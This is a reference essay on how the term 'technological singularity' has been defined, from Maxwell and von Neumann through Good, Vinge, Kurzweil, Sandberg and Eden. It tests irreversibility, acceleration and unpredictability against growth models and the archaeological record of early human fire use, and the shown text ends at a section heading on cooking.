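# What counts as a technological singularity: irreversibility, sudden acceleration and unpredictability, from fire to artificial intelligence

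## Where the term comes from and what it has meant

A technological singularity is a break in human affairs, driven by technology, after which people can no longer live as they did before or foresee what comes next as they once could. Writers disagree about almost everything else, including what would cause it, how long it would last and whether it has already happened. Recent uses of the term mostly concern artificial intelligence (AI), and in particular superintelligence, a machine intellect that far surpasses humans in nearly all intellectual work. An older, broader use covers any technology. Some writers who use the term this way hold that singularities have already happened, and usually name the control of fire, the move to farming and the Industrial Revolution.

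Three features recur in definitions of the singularity. Irreversibility means people cannot return to their earlier way of life. Sudden acceleration means growth or change speeds up abruptly. Unpredictability means people living before the singularity did not, or could not, foresee what came after it. The writers who shaped the term weighted these features very differently and disagreed on whether a singularity requires superintelligence.

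### The word in mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function is undefined or otherwise stops behaving smoothly. The inventor Ray Kurzweil uses the function y = 1/x as his example in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). When x is 0.1, y is 10; when x is 0.001, y is 1,000; and as x shrinks towards zero, y grows without limit. The function never reaches infinity, because division by zero is undefined and so y has no value when x is zero.

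Physicists use "singularity" for the centre of a black hole. When a massive star collapses, the equations lead to a point of zero volume and infinite density. An event horizon surrounds that point, and nothing inside the horizon can escape, not even light. Kurzweil remarks that the horizon has a finite size and that the forces are also finite, though enormous, anywhere they could be measured.

A black hole therefore provides two analogies for historical change. The centre, where a quantity becomes infinite, is an analogy for sudden acceleration. The horizon is an analogy for unpredictability, because an outside observer cannot see in, and for irreversibility, because a traveller who crosses it cannot come back. The computer scientist Amnon Eden uses the horizon for both in *The Singularity Controversy* (2016). Much of what people have written about "the singularity" is about the horizon rather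 than the centre.

Hardly anyone expects progress to become infinite. Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, complains that the word "singularity" has led critics to assume it means infinite progress, and so to dismiss the idea as unphysical. He quotes work by the physicist Didier Sornette that treats the infinity as an idealisation, a sign that a "change of regime" is coming. On this view, a formula that goes to infinity at some date is useful as a warning that it will stop applying by then.

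### Maxwell and von Neumann

The physicist James Clerk Maxwell applied the term to human life well before anyone tied it to technology. In his essay on Determinism and Free Will (1873), he asked whether the progress of physics favours the view that everything is fixed in advance. His answer depended on stability. He called a system stable when a tiny change in its present state makes only a tiny change later on, and unstable when such a change can make a sizeable difference within a finite time. An unstable system can't be predicted because nobody measures the present perfectly. Maxwell called the places where this instability occurs "singular points". His examples include a rock that frost has loosened on a mountainside, a spark that sets a forest alight, and "the little word which sets the world a fighting".

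Maxwell stressed only one of the three features, unpredictability, and in a mild form. A man on a watershed can see both valleys but cannot tell which one a small push will send him into. Maxwell also thought that singular points are isolated and that one can still use statistics to predict how crowds behave. His essay does not discuss acceleration, and the upheavals he had in mind do not require superintelligence, since even a potato spore can cause them.

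The first known use of "singularity" for technological progress as a whole comes from a conversation between the mathematician John von Neumann and his friend Stanislaw Ulam. Ulam's obituary of von Neumann, *John von Neumann* (1958), summarizes it in one sentence. They had talked about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs in their familiar form "could not continue". The sentence is Ulam's paraphrase, although Kurzweil and others print it as von Neumann's own statement. Ulam did not say which of them chose the word.

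The sentence describes acceleration and then a break that sounds irreversible, without mentioning thinking machines. Just before it, Ulam recalls von Neumann's worry that humanity might lose interest in abstract science and that "entirely different things may occupy the human mind". This suggests that the two men were discussing a change in human life and values.

It is less clear whether the remark was also about unpredictability. As mathematicians, Ulam and von Neumann would have known the technical sense of "essential singularity". The function 1/x grows without limit near zero, but in every neighbourhood of an essential singularity, however small, a function of a complex variable comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. Ulam also writes that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his forecasts by "a sort of analytic continuation", a procedure for extending a function beyond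 the region where it is known. That procedure cannot carry a function through an essential singularity, so if the two men meant the phrase technically, they were saying that extrapolation fails at the break. But Ulam did not say so, and the phrase may have been only a mathematician's figure of speech.

### Good and the intelligence explosion

Superintelligence entered the discussion by another door. The statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), worked from talks that he had given in 1962 and 1963, according to a note of his that the blog flyingpenguin reproduces in *Good 1964*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. This is the ancestor of the modern notion of superintelligence. His argument then takes only a few steps:

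1. An ultraintelligent machine outdoes every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again.

Good called the result an "intelligence explosion," a rapid rise in machine intelligence driven by recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems improves the next. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

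The first round of improvement follows from the definition, but an explosion also requires that later improvements not become harder faster than the designers become better. If each gain takes much more effort than the one before it, machines can go on improving themselves and still slow down. Calling the process an "explosion" assumes that this won't happen. Good was also wrong about the timing, since he thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century.

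Of the three features, Good stressed sudden acceleration most. He implied irreversibility by writing that human intelligence would be "left far behind", and said little about whether people could foresee the outcome. His argument requires superintelligence, but he was describing an intelligence explosion rather than defining a singularity, and later writers joined the two ideas.

### Vinge and the unknowable future

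Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, joined them. He coined the term at least ten years before 1993, the date Sandberg gives. In the entry *Singularity* in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, Vinge recalls that he first said "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. The entry also prints a passage from his short article in the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni*. There Vinge predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He was thinking partly of his own trade, and wrote that an author who wanted to set an intelligible story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between to hold technology back.

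*Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, is the fuller statement and describes all three features. Progress would speed up because superhuman minds would drive it and would create still more intelligent minds on a shorter time scale. The human era would end, and nobody could say much about what came afterwards, since "our old models must be discarded". Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

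He explains the acceleration by comparison with the past. Animals adapt by natural selection, which has to test each solution in the world, and this takes generations and many deaths. Humans can try things out in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such trials much faster still would be roughly as far ahead of humans as humans are of other animals.

Vinge's superhuman minds need not be machines. He listed four routes to them: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He also distinguished weak superhumanity, a human-like mind running faster, from strong superhumanity, a different kind of mind. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether running a dog's mind at great speed for a thousand years of dog life would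 ever produce human insight. The distinction matters for unpredictability because humans could in principle follow the reasoning of a merely fast mind if they had enough time, but Vinge thought the strong grade was the better guide to the world after the singularity.

Vinge explicitly included superintelligence in the definition. He thought von Neumann had been thinking of "normal progress", whereas for him "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Without it, he thought, humanity would merely get a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed. In a 2001 interview, also quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he granted that he and von Neumann agreed on one point, that the situation would become unknowable. That is a generous reading of von Neumann's remark, since Ulam's sentence does not mention knowledge. Vinge made unpredictability central. He told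 *Wired* in 1995, in an interview held in Elon University's collection of early predictions, that he used the word "singularity" because things beyond that point are "completely unknowable".

### Kurzweil's smooth curve

Kurzweil's book made the term popular and changed its meaning again. He defines the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid and deep that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". Irreversibility is part of the definition, and his argument rests on acceleration. He claims that the rate at which people adopt fundamentally new technical approaches doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate.

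Yet Kurzweil denies that there is a real discontinuity. He says growth rates stay finite throughout, and the change looks like a rupture only to people who have not merged with their technology. His idea of a "knee of the curve", beyond which exponential growth becomes explosive, is weak because exponential growth has a constant doubling time. No point on the curve differs in kind from any other, and where it seems to bend depends on the scale of the axes. Kurzweil adds a second level of growth, in which the growth rate itself rises, but that curve has no break either.

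He also makes a weaker claim about unpredictability than Vinge does. He finds it difficult, "although not impossible", to see past the horizon, and he spends much of a long book describing what he expects there. His defining sentence doesn't mention superintelligence, but the text around it makes clear that he expects non-biological intelligence to outgrow biological intelligence and then redesign itself in an ever faster cycle.

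One of his charts plots agriculture, writing, printing and the Industrial Revolution on a nearly straight line that starts with the origin of life, with the time to the next event always shrinking. Farming and industry are on the chart as steps towards the singularity, so someone who accepts the smooth line has no particular reason to call either of them a singularity in its own right.

### Nine meanings and one formula

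Sandberg surveyed the literature and listed nine meanings of the term. He found that many writers, including Vinge, mixed several of them at once.

| Meaning | In short | A proponent |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and takes the economy and society with it | Ray Kurzweil |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the making of better technology | Flake |
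| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems make themselves smarter in a strong feedback loop | I. J. Good |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Technology produces minds smarter than human ones | Singularity Institute |
| Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman minds make the future impossible to predict | Vernor Vinge |
| Phase transition | Life or society shifts to a new form of organisation | Valentin Turchin |
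| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises payoffs and instability until a crisis comes | Didier Sornette |
| Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-curve, and the singularity is where it starts to slow | Theodore Modis |
| Infinite progress | The rate of progress becomes infinite at a finite date | Few if any; perhaps Frank Tipler |

Sandberg sorts the most important of these meanings into three main groups: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence. The first two correspond to sudden acceleration and unpredictability. Irreversibility has no group of its own, though it is prominent in both Ulam's sentence and Kurzweil's definition; the closest of the nine meanings is the phase transition. Only two of the nine, the intelligence explosion and the emergence of superintelligence, require superintelligence by their wording.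 A prediction horizon does not require it, since Sandberg allows that rapid change could be the cause instead.

This variety has led some critics to say that the term is too ambiguous to use. Eden, who co-edited a volume of essays on the subject in 2013, disagrees, arguing that the careful accounts share a core, which he writes as a sum: singularity = acceleration + discontinuity + superintelligence. Acceleration is rising growth in some quantity, such as computing power per dollar or economic output. Discontinuity is a turning point in history, which he explains using the event horizon. Superintelligence, whether of machines or of enhanced humans, is the level of intellect at which measures such as IQ scores lose their meaning. He notes that the definition in the 2013 volume left out superintelligence because he and his co-authors took it as implied.

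Eden's discontinuity combines a point of no return with a limit on foresight. Separating the two and leaving out superintelligence gives something close to the three features of irreversibility, sudden acceleration and unpredictability. That raises the question of whether a definition of the singularity can justifiably omit superintelligence.

Eden's formula does not settle whether there were earlier singularities, because he claims it for "all careful expositions of a technological singularity occurring by the mid-21st century". Those expositions are forecasts, nearly all about AI or enhanced humans, so they naturally have superintelligence in common. A survey of them cannot establish whether an event of the same kind occurred ten thousand years ago. Eden himself lists this among the questions on which accounts disagree: is the singularity unique, "or have there been others?"

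Vinge has the better argument for keeping superintelligence in the definition. As long as humans are the most intelligent beings, they make the changes and have to live with them, and it is hard to see why the result should be beyond their understanding in principle. But if the definition requires superintelligence, no past event can qualify, because Neolithic farmers and Lancashire mill owners built nothing more intelligent than themselves. One could relax the condition to an intellect far above any that came before. That would include the rise of humankind, Vinge's favourite comparison, but it would still rule out farming and industry before anyone had looked at the evidence.

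Von Neumann did not make superintelligence part of the definition. If it is left out, fire, farming and industry can be tested as possible singularities, and AI has to meet the same criteria.

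## The three criteria and how to test for them

Other conditions besides superintelligence can also rule out past singularities in advance. Transpolitica's book chapter *What is the Singularity?* sets four: a "forthcoming unprecedented radical discontinuity" in human history, set off by AI that is comprehensively more intelligent than humans, lasting perhaps a decade at most, with outcomes that people cannot in practice foresee. Since the break has to be forthcoming, no past event can qualify. In *The Advent of Technological Singularity*, Lara, Lizcano and colleagues (2019) describe a singularity as a unique, disruptive event with irreversible implications, whose consequences humans can neither understand nor predict. If it must be unique, at most one event can qualify. They calculate an 83% probability that machines will surpass human intelligence, but they assigned the underlying probabilities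 themselves, and they do not explain how to check whether an event was irreversible or impossible to understand.

Another study starts from the same concept and reaches the opposite result. It derives four main characteristics of a technological singularity, applies them to history, and isolates four technologies "worthy of being called 'singularities'". Its abstract names neither the characteristics nor the technologies, but it lists the technologies' effects: they drastically changed how humans interact with their environment, see their place in the universe and organise themselves, boosted human intelligence, and account for explosions in population. A change can have such large effects without being irreversible, sudden or hard to foresee, so the list doesn't show whether the technologies meet those three criteria.

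Each of the three criteria below has a looser and a stricter reading. This distinction is a working tool for this reference and has no standing in the literature. It is useful because two people who agree on every fact about farming, for example, can still disagree on whether it was irreversible if one uses the looser reading and the other the stricter.

| Criterion | Looser reading | Stricter reading |
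|---|---|---|
| Irreversibility | Humanity as a whole did not go back, though some groups did | Going back would mean mass death or collapse |
| Sudden acceleration | Growth speeds up within less than one doubling time of the era before | Growth speeds up within a human lifetime |
| Unpredictability | Nobody foresaw the outcome | Nobody living before it could have understood the outcome |

The doubling time is the time a growing quantity takes to double.

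### Irreversibility

People may fail to return to an older way of life because they have forgotten how it worked. A family that has bought its food for ten generations no longer knows which local plants are poisonous. Losing this knowledge is a serious but usually temporary obstacle, since people worked these things out once and could do so again, though some would die in the process.

Dependence is harder to undo. A technology may support far more people than the older way of life could, so most of them would starve without it. It may also have changed human bodies, if natural selection let an ability decay once the technology made it unnecessary. Knowing how to live the older way doesn't help much in either case. For example, hunting and gathering could not feed eight billion people, even if they all knew how to do it perfectly.

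Competition can make a technology hard to refuse. A group can live well enough without a new weapon until neighbours who have it take its land. Vinge made this argument in a 1997 interview that Max More quotes in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*. Asked whether anyone should try to prevent the singularity, he answered that some technologies give "immediate and enormous advantages" to whoever develops them, and that laws against them guarantee only that "the law passers and the abstainers will be the losers". He was talking about refusing a technology, but the same pressure acts on people who already have it and want to give it up.

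One can distinguish competition from dependence by imagining that everybody gave up the technology on the same day. If competition were the only obstacle, the old way of life would work again, because no group would fall behind its neighbours. If people depended on the technology, large numbers of them would die. Competition can satisfy the looser reading because, in practice, people never all stop on the same day. Lost knowledge can also satisfy it, at least for a while. The stricter reading nearly always requires dependence.

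Dependence can develop after a transition. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry studied the major transitions in evolution, in which units that once reproduced alone came to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole, as when single cells formed many-celled bodies. Sandberg includes these transitions among his models of a singularity and notes that the merged parts often come to depend on the larger entity. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry gave one reason for this dependence, which they called "contingent irreversibility". After a long time inside the whole, a part may have lost the ability to live alone through changes that had little to do with why it joined.

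Mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, are an example of irreversibility. They descend from free-living bacteria, but most of their genes have since moved to the cell nucleus or disappeared, and they can no longer live on their own. Sex in mammals is another example. Some mammalian genes work only in the copy that comes from the father, so female mammals, unlike some female lizards, cannot produce young alone. This arrangement arose long after sexual reproduction, so it is not why sex evolved, but it now prevents mammals from abandoning sex.

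Applied to technology, contingent irreversibility separates the date when people adopted something from the date when they could no longer do without it. Suppose a town lays water pipes as a convenience. In the first year the townspeople could go back to their wells. A century later they cannot, because they have filled in the wells and the town has grown tenfold. Nobody laid the pipes to make the town dependent on them. A judgment about irreversibility therefore needs a date, which may be long after the technology was invented.

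The stricter reading concerns how much harm going back would do, rather than how long people would stay in that earlier state. Vinge separated the two when he discussed the collapse of civilization in Lightspeed's *Vernor Vinge*. He thought even a fairly mild collapse would almost certainly kill both him and his interviewer, but he expected the survivors to rebuild quickly. Unlike early humans, who spent tens of thousands of years with no idea of what could be done, the survivors would know that advanced technology was possible. They would also have the ruins of cities, which Vinge imagined as richer in ore than most natural deposits and full of ready-made steel beams. He made an exception for fossil fuels, because people have already burned the easily reached ones.

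Vinge had come to agree with another novelist, David Weber, that parts of the world would regain the technology of 1800 to 1900 within one human lifetime of the crash, though the population would take much longer to recover. This is informed guesswork by two science-fiction writers. If they are right, the loss of modern technology would be catastrophic but fairly short, and the transition that produced that technology would count as irreversible on both readings.

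### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

A quantity x that grows exponentially at a continuous 1% a year, so that dx/dt = 0.01x, doubles about every 69 years (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 0.01) for as long as the rule holds. It eventually becomes enormous, but it is still finite at every date.

In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate itself rises as the quantity grows. A simple case is dx/dt = 0.01x². Dividing both sides by x gives a growth rate of 0.01x, which is 1% a year when x is 1, 2% when x is 2 and 4% when x is 4. If x starts at 1, the solution is x = 100/(100 − t), where t is the time in years. So x reaches 2 at year 50, 4 at year 75 and 8 at year 87.5. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, and the infinite series 50 + 25 + 12.5 + ... adds up to 100 years. The formula divides by zero at year 100, which is called the finite-time singularity.

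| Size reached, starting from 1 | Exponential growth at 1% a year | Hyperbolic growth, dx/dt = 0.01x² |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | year 69 | year 50 |
| 4 | year 139 | year 75 |
| 8 | year 208 | year 87.5 |
| 16 | year 277 | year 93.75 |
| 1,024 | year 693 | year 99.9 |

The two curves are hard to tell apart early on. After ten years the exponential one has reached 1.105 and the hyperbolic one 1.111, a difference that would be too small to detect in almost any historical data.

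The shape of the curve depends on how strongly growth feeds back on itself. Sandberg discusses a general equation for the growth of knowledge, X′ = gX^φ, in which X is the stock of knowledge, g is a constant and the exponent φ (phi) measures how much existing knowledge helps to produce more. Growth is exponential if φ is exactly 1, but if φ is even slightly higher, X reaches infinity at a finite date. Some economists have rejected values above 1 because nobody can have infinite knowledge. Sandberg replies that a model can describe current growth well without holding for all time.

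Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, shows how exponential growth could become hyperbolic. While humans do the engineering, AI improves at a rate set by human intelligence, which the model treats as fixed, so growth is exponential. Once AI equals its engineers and takes over from them, its own rising intelligence sets the rate. The equation then becomes dA = kA²dt, the hyperbolic case above, where A is the level of AI and k is a constant.

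Kendiukhov applies the model to processor speed, assuming that it doubles every 18 months and that humans start 100 times ahead. AI then catches up after about 10 years and reaches infinity about 2 years later. The last stage is short because, under this equation, the time left is always 1 divided by the current growth rate. That is 100 years at 1% a year, and about 2.2 years at the 46% a year implied by an 18-month doubling time. Processor speed is a poor stand-in for intelligence, and Kendiukhov presents the calculation only as an illustration.

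If the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of the engineer's intelligence, AI's intelligence grows faster than any exponential curve but never reaches infinity at a finite date. Kendiukhov points out that exponential growth in the period before AI takes over is consistent with both this outcome and a finite-time singularity. A long record of steady exponential growth is therefore not evidence for or against such a singularity.

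### Kelly's objection and the date of a change

The writer Kevin Kelly argues in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near* that an exponential curve contains no singularity. On ordinary axes, the curve seems to shoot upwards just where the chart stops. Extending the chart by ten years flattens the stretch that looked vertical and makes a new vertical stretch appear at the new end. Someone who drew the chart in 1800 would have concluded that the upturn was happening then. On a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same amount, the curve becomes a straight line and the upturn disappears. Kelly concludes that the singularity is "a phantom" that appears whenever people look back along an exponential curve.

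The mathematics supports him, for the same reason that Kurzweil's "knee of the curve" fails. A quantity that grows 1% a year multiplies by about 2.7 every century, so anyone looking back over the past hundred years sees the same growth, whenever they live.

In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), Kurzweil agreed with Kelly that an exponential "looks the same everywhere", but argued that steady growth can still become explosive in its effects. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the network grew from 10 million nodes to 80 million along a curve of the same shape, and it changed the world.

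That is a reasonable point, but it implies that the singularity can't be found in the curve. Ten million nodes mattered more than 10,000 because of how people used the network, so one would have to look for the threshold in that use.

Kurzweil and Kelly also argued over Kurzweil's straight-line chart of milestones. The blogger Kevin Drum had extended the line to the present, which seemed to show the singularity happening now. Kurzweil correctly called the extension invalid because the chart's time axis is logarithmic too. A logarithmic axis that counts years back from today can never reach today, since zero has no logarithm. But this also supports Kelly, because milestones on such a chart will seem to crowd towards whatever date its maker counts back from.

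Kelly's objection works against anyone who finds a singularity in growth at a constant rate, but not against the claim that growth moved from one rate to another at a certain time. This is a better answer to Kelly than Kurzweil's. On a chart with ordinary time and a logarithmic scale for size, steady growth is a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. Suppose a quantity grows at 0.1% a year for several thousand years, doubling about every 693 years, and then shifts to 1% a year, doubling about every 69. The line bends, and stretching the axes does not change the date of the bend. Kendiukhov similarly treats an upward departure from a straight line on a logarithmic scale as a possible sign of an approaching finite-time singularity.

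Both readings of sudden acceleration measure how long such a bend takes. In the example, a change spread over 500 years would satisfy the looser reading but not the stricter one. When growth is slow, the looser reading counts even very gradual changes as sudden. If population had been doubling every 5,000 years, for example, a change spread over 150 generations would qualify.

The stricter reading can also become the looser one. An economy that grows at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, which is less than a human lifetime. If its growth then sped up over 50 years, the change would fit within a lifetime but not within the earlier doubling time, so it would pass the normally stricter reading and fail the normally looser one. This reversal applies to any change that starts from modern growth, but not to early transitions, when doubling took centuries or longer. Any assessment of a change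 from modern growth therefore has to include the number of years it took.

Both readings also assume that growth was fairly steady beforehand. Hyperbolic growth is never steady, because its doubling time keeps shrinking, and on a logarithmic scale the curve bends upwards everywhere. The only special date in the formula is the one at which it reaches infinity. It therefore matters whether past growth was a series of steady growth modes, as the economist Robin Hanson proposes, or one long hyperbola, as some curves fitted to population data suggest.

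A claim of sudden acceleration also needs a named quantity, such as population or economic output, and data from before and after the supposed acceleration, because steady progress can seem sudden. Sandberg describes a "linear takeover", in which machine intelligence rises at a constant rate while human intelligence stays the same. People may still feel that machines have suddenly leapt ahead, because they pay little attention to differences between machines that are all far below human level.

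### Unforeseen and unintelligible

Predicting something is different from understanding it, and people can often do only one of the two. Sailors forecast tides long before anyone could explain them, and a meteorologist can explain last night's storm but could not have forecast it a month ahead. Definitions of the singularity tend to treat the two as one. Lara and colleagues, for example, call its consequences impossible to understand and predict. On the looser reading, unpredictability means that people cannot predict the consequences, while on the stricter reading it means that they cannot understand them.

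Vinge drew this distinction with a thought experiment, which he repeats in Lightspeed. If a time machine brought Mark Twain to the twenty-first century, you could explain the modern world to him in a day or two, but a goldfish could never understand it, however you explained it. Vinge accepted that new inventions had always had unexpected consequences, but people could understand those consequences once they had happened. He thought this would no longer be true after superhuman intelligence arrived.

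Twain is an easy case because he died in 1910 and had lived with railways, telegraphs and newspapers, so most of what he would need to learn extends something he already knew. Someone born 15,000 years ago would need much longer than two days. But the stricter reading sets no time limit. If the newcomer could learn with years of patient teaching, then a person from before the transition could have understood the outcome, and the transition fails the test.

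This makes the stricter reading very hard for any past technology to meet. If people before and after a change have the same kind of brain, the earlier ones can probably learn what the later ones know. The most likely exceptions are changes so old that the people before them had different minds, and future changes that produce minds unlike ours. So the stricter reading brings back much of what Vinge wanted from superintelligence, even though the definition does not mention superintelligence.

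The looser reading has the opposite weakness. Almost everything passes, because hardly any major invention turned out as people expected. It is also hard to test for prehistory, because nobody left a record of what they expected. The result also depends on how much of an outcome people must have foreseen. Transpolitica gives the example of a terrorist who wires a nuclear bomb to a trigger that depends on radioactive decay. Anyone can predict that the explosion will be devastating, even though nobody can predict when it will happen. Similarly, people may correctly expect an enormous change but be wrong about its date or details, so the useful evidence is whether anybody foresaw the main consequences.

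A change can also go unnoticed while it is happening. In The Technium, Kelly calls language and writing singularities of a sort, but thinks the change felt smooth and ordinary to the people who acquired them. He imagines cavemen round a fire, one of whom announces that they are all talking, while the others can't see what he means. If Kelly is right, we can infer little from the absence of alarm among contemporaries. People who did not notice a transition did not foresee it, but they might have understood it if someone had explained it to them.

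It also matters who does the understanding. In Lightspeed, Vinge mentions a friend in robotics who accepted all his predictions except the one about unintelligibility. The friend said the future would make sense to anyone whose own intelligence was rising along with the curve, and he intended to be one of them. Vinge agreed that people with enhanced minds could understand a world that "the likes of you and me" could not. The stricter reading therefore has to mean unenhanced people, as they were before the change. Otherwise the same transition could pass or fail depending on who had been enhanced.

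### Does superintelligence defeat prediction?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, commenting on Vinge's essay in 1998, separated three claims that Vinge had combined: that progress would become almost vertical, that superintelligence would arrive, and that the result would be unpredictable. He argued that the first two could be true without the third, since even superintelligence might leave the future partly predictable. He thought it unfortunate that some writers had made unpredictability part of the definition of a singularity, because it created "a mental block".

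Bostrom pointed out that unpredictability is a strong claim: it means that people cannot know anything about the world after the singularity, not just that they currently know little. If that were true, nobody would have a reason to try to bring about a good outcome, because nobody could tell which present actions would help.

He then offered some predictions of his own. A superintelligence would probably spread into space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent agents competed, economic reasoning would predict some of their behaviour. His most ambitious idea was what he called the track hypothesis, which has roughly these steps:

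1. Humans will create the superintelligence, or become it, and so can influence its values.
2. Its technology will be powerful enough to reshape the world to suit those values.
3. It will have no reason to change its most basic values, so the world will move towards whatever state satisfies them best.
4. Someone who knows which values the most influential people hold when they create it can therefore predict, in outline, where the world will end up.

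The first step of Bostrom's argument is weak. He allowed that a superintelligence might end up with values its creators never intended, but treated this as the result of a serious mistake. If such mistakes are likely, we can predict very little from the creators' values. His argument does show that superior intelligence doesn't by itself make a mind's behaviour unpredictable. For example, a weak chess player facing a grandmaster can predict who will win, though not the moves.

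Bostrom also accepted part of the goldfish comparison. Even if people knew that a superintelligence would maximise pleasure, they might be unable to work out what physical arrangement would achieve that, or to imagine how it would feel to live in it. In that sense the future could be unintelligible and still predictable in many useful respects. A transition to superintelligence might therefore meet the stricter reading of unpredictability but not the looser one, even though the names suggest that the looser one is easier to meet.

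Robin Hanson, replying to Vinge in the same year, doubted the goldfish comparison. He argued that goldfish fail to understand humans because they seem to have no capacity for abstract thought, not because they are a certain amount less intelligent. Humans have that capacity, along with a general language in which they can describe minds very different from their own, and groups of people already understand systems that no single member could. Hanson expected the future to become gradually harder to predict the further ahead we look, as it always has, with no point beyond which we can foresee nothing. His argument makes it plausible that humans could follow an explanation of a superior mind in general terms, but it does not show that they could follow the details within a lifetime, or keep up while those details were changing.

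Vinge maintained his view in a 2008 interview, which David Orban published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*. He said he was probably more strongly on the side of the event horizon than most people, and repeated his goldfish comparison. But he added that human actions would matter to the outcome, "hopefully in beneficial ways", especially if the transition took years. That is hard to reconcile with a future about which nothing can be known, because people can only aim at a beneficial outcome if they have some idea of which actions lead to it.

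## The control of fire

Fire is the oldest technology that writers propose as a past singularity. Fabius Maximus' blog post *Looking at technological singularities in our past & future* lists "the discovery of fire" ahead of farming and writing because it gave people power over their environment.

"Discovery" suggests a single event, but archaeologists distinguish three abilities, which Davis, Hatch and colleagues (2025), in *Earliest evidence of making fire*, call harvesting, maintaining and making. People harvest fire when they take a burning branch from a wildfire. They maintain it by feeding it and carrying embers from camp to camp. They make it when they strike sparks or rub wood until it catches. A group that can only harvest fire has to wait for lightning, and a group that can maintain fire but not make it must never let the last one go out. Sandgathe (2017), in *Identifying and Describing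 Pattern and Process in the Evolution of Hominin Use of Fire*, warns that archaeologists also have to define "controlled" and "habitual" use before they can date either. (Hominins are humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees.)

### Using fire and keeping it

Burnt stones beside ancient tools don't prove that anyone used fire, because a wildfire can sweep over an abandoned camp. This casts doubt on the oldest candidates, Koobi Fora and Chesowanja in Kenya, both about 1.5 million years old. Sandgathe sees only a "vanishingly small" chance that any open-air site of that age escaped natural fire (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2017). The burnt material at Chesowanja consists of a few lumps of baked clay found among many stone tools, and *The discovery of fire by humans* concedes that the lumps could have come from a natural fire next to the site.

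Caves are better places to look for early fire. At Wonderwerk Cave in South Africa, researchers had already found wood ash, burnt bone and heat-fractured tools in a layer about 1 million years old, though the layer's magnetism also fits a date of about 750,000 years. In *New evidence for Early Pleistocene use of fire at Wonderwerk Cave*, Marin-Monfort, Shaw and colleagues (2026) report burning in a lower layer, between 1.07 and 1.79 million years old.

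The team examined the bones of small mammals in pellets that barn owls had coughed up. Pellets covered the cave floor and burned easily, and people had no reason to cook them, so the scorched bones show where fire touched the ground. The team used infrared spectroscopy to detect a change in bone mineral that happens above about 537 °C, and checked whether the bones glowed red through a filter under blue light, as burnt bone does. Both tests identified all 32 white and grey bones from the lower layer as burnt.

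These bones lay about 30 metres from the entrance, too deep for a wildfire to reach. The burning was also patchy and occurred in two layers separated by tens of thousands of years, so hominins probably carried fire into the cave more than once. Marin-Monfort and colleagues found no sign of cooking. They think people took fire from the landscape and kept it going until it burned out.

Evidence for longer control comes from Gesher Benot Ya'aqov, a lakeside site in Israel about 780,000 years old. People there repeatedly burned things in the same spots, which the excavators interpret as hearths. According to *A bioenergetic approach favors the preservation and protection of prey, not cooking*, they also cooked fish. Davis and colleagues, however, count the site among the early ones that are hard to interpret.

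### Making fire at Barnham

None of these sites shows that anyone could light a fire. The earliest claimed evidence of fire-lighting comes from Barnham, a disused clay pit in Suffolk, England, where Davis and colleagues excavated a soil more than 400,000 years old. They found a patch of reddened silt about 55 by 30 centimetres and up to 8 centimetres thick. Heat had cracked or reddened 76% of the stone artefacts in that part of the site, including four handaxes.

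Several test results are evidence against a wildfire. Microscopy showed that the red colour came from haematite, a mineral that forms when iron-rich sediment is heated, and that the haematite had formed in place. Samples from just beside the patch showed no heating. Infrared tests showed that some of the sediment had reached more than 750 °C.

The team also heated unburnt soil from the site in the laboratory and compared its magnetic properties with those of the patch. The closest match was soil heated 12 or more times for four hours each, which suggests that people returned to the same hearth. The patch was still much less magnetic than the laboratory samples, and the team suggests that unheated clay later washed into it. The team does not claim to know how many fires there were.

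Burning wood also leaves compounds called polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons. The light ones can drift far, while the heavy ones tend to settle near the fire. Of nine samples, only the one from the patch contained more heavy than light compounds, and its chemistry did not match the record of wildfires in the region.

All this is good evidence that people kept fires at Barnham. The claim that they lit them themselves depends on two small fragments of pyrite, an iron mineral that throws sparks when struck against flint. Pyrite is very rare in the area. Geologists had examined more than 121,000 stones from 26 sites in the region without finding any. Davis and colleagues conclude that someone brought it from elsewhere to light fires.

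That is plausible, but neither fragment lay beside the reddened patch. One was among heated flints about 45 metres to the east, and the other was on the old soil surface in a different trench and may have moved. Glacial deposits could also have brought pyrite into the area, though the stone counts make this unlikely. The evidence for making fire is therefore weaker than the evidence for maintaining it.

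### Cooking and the date of the change

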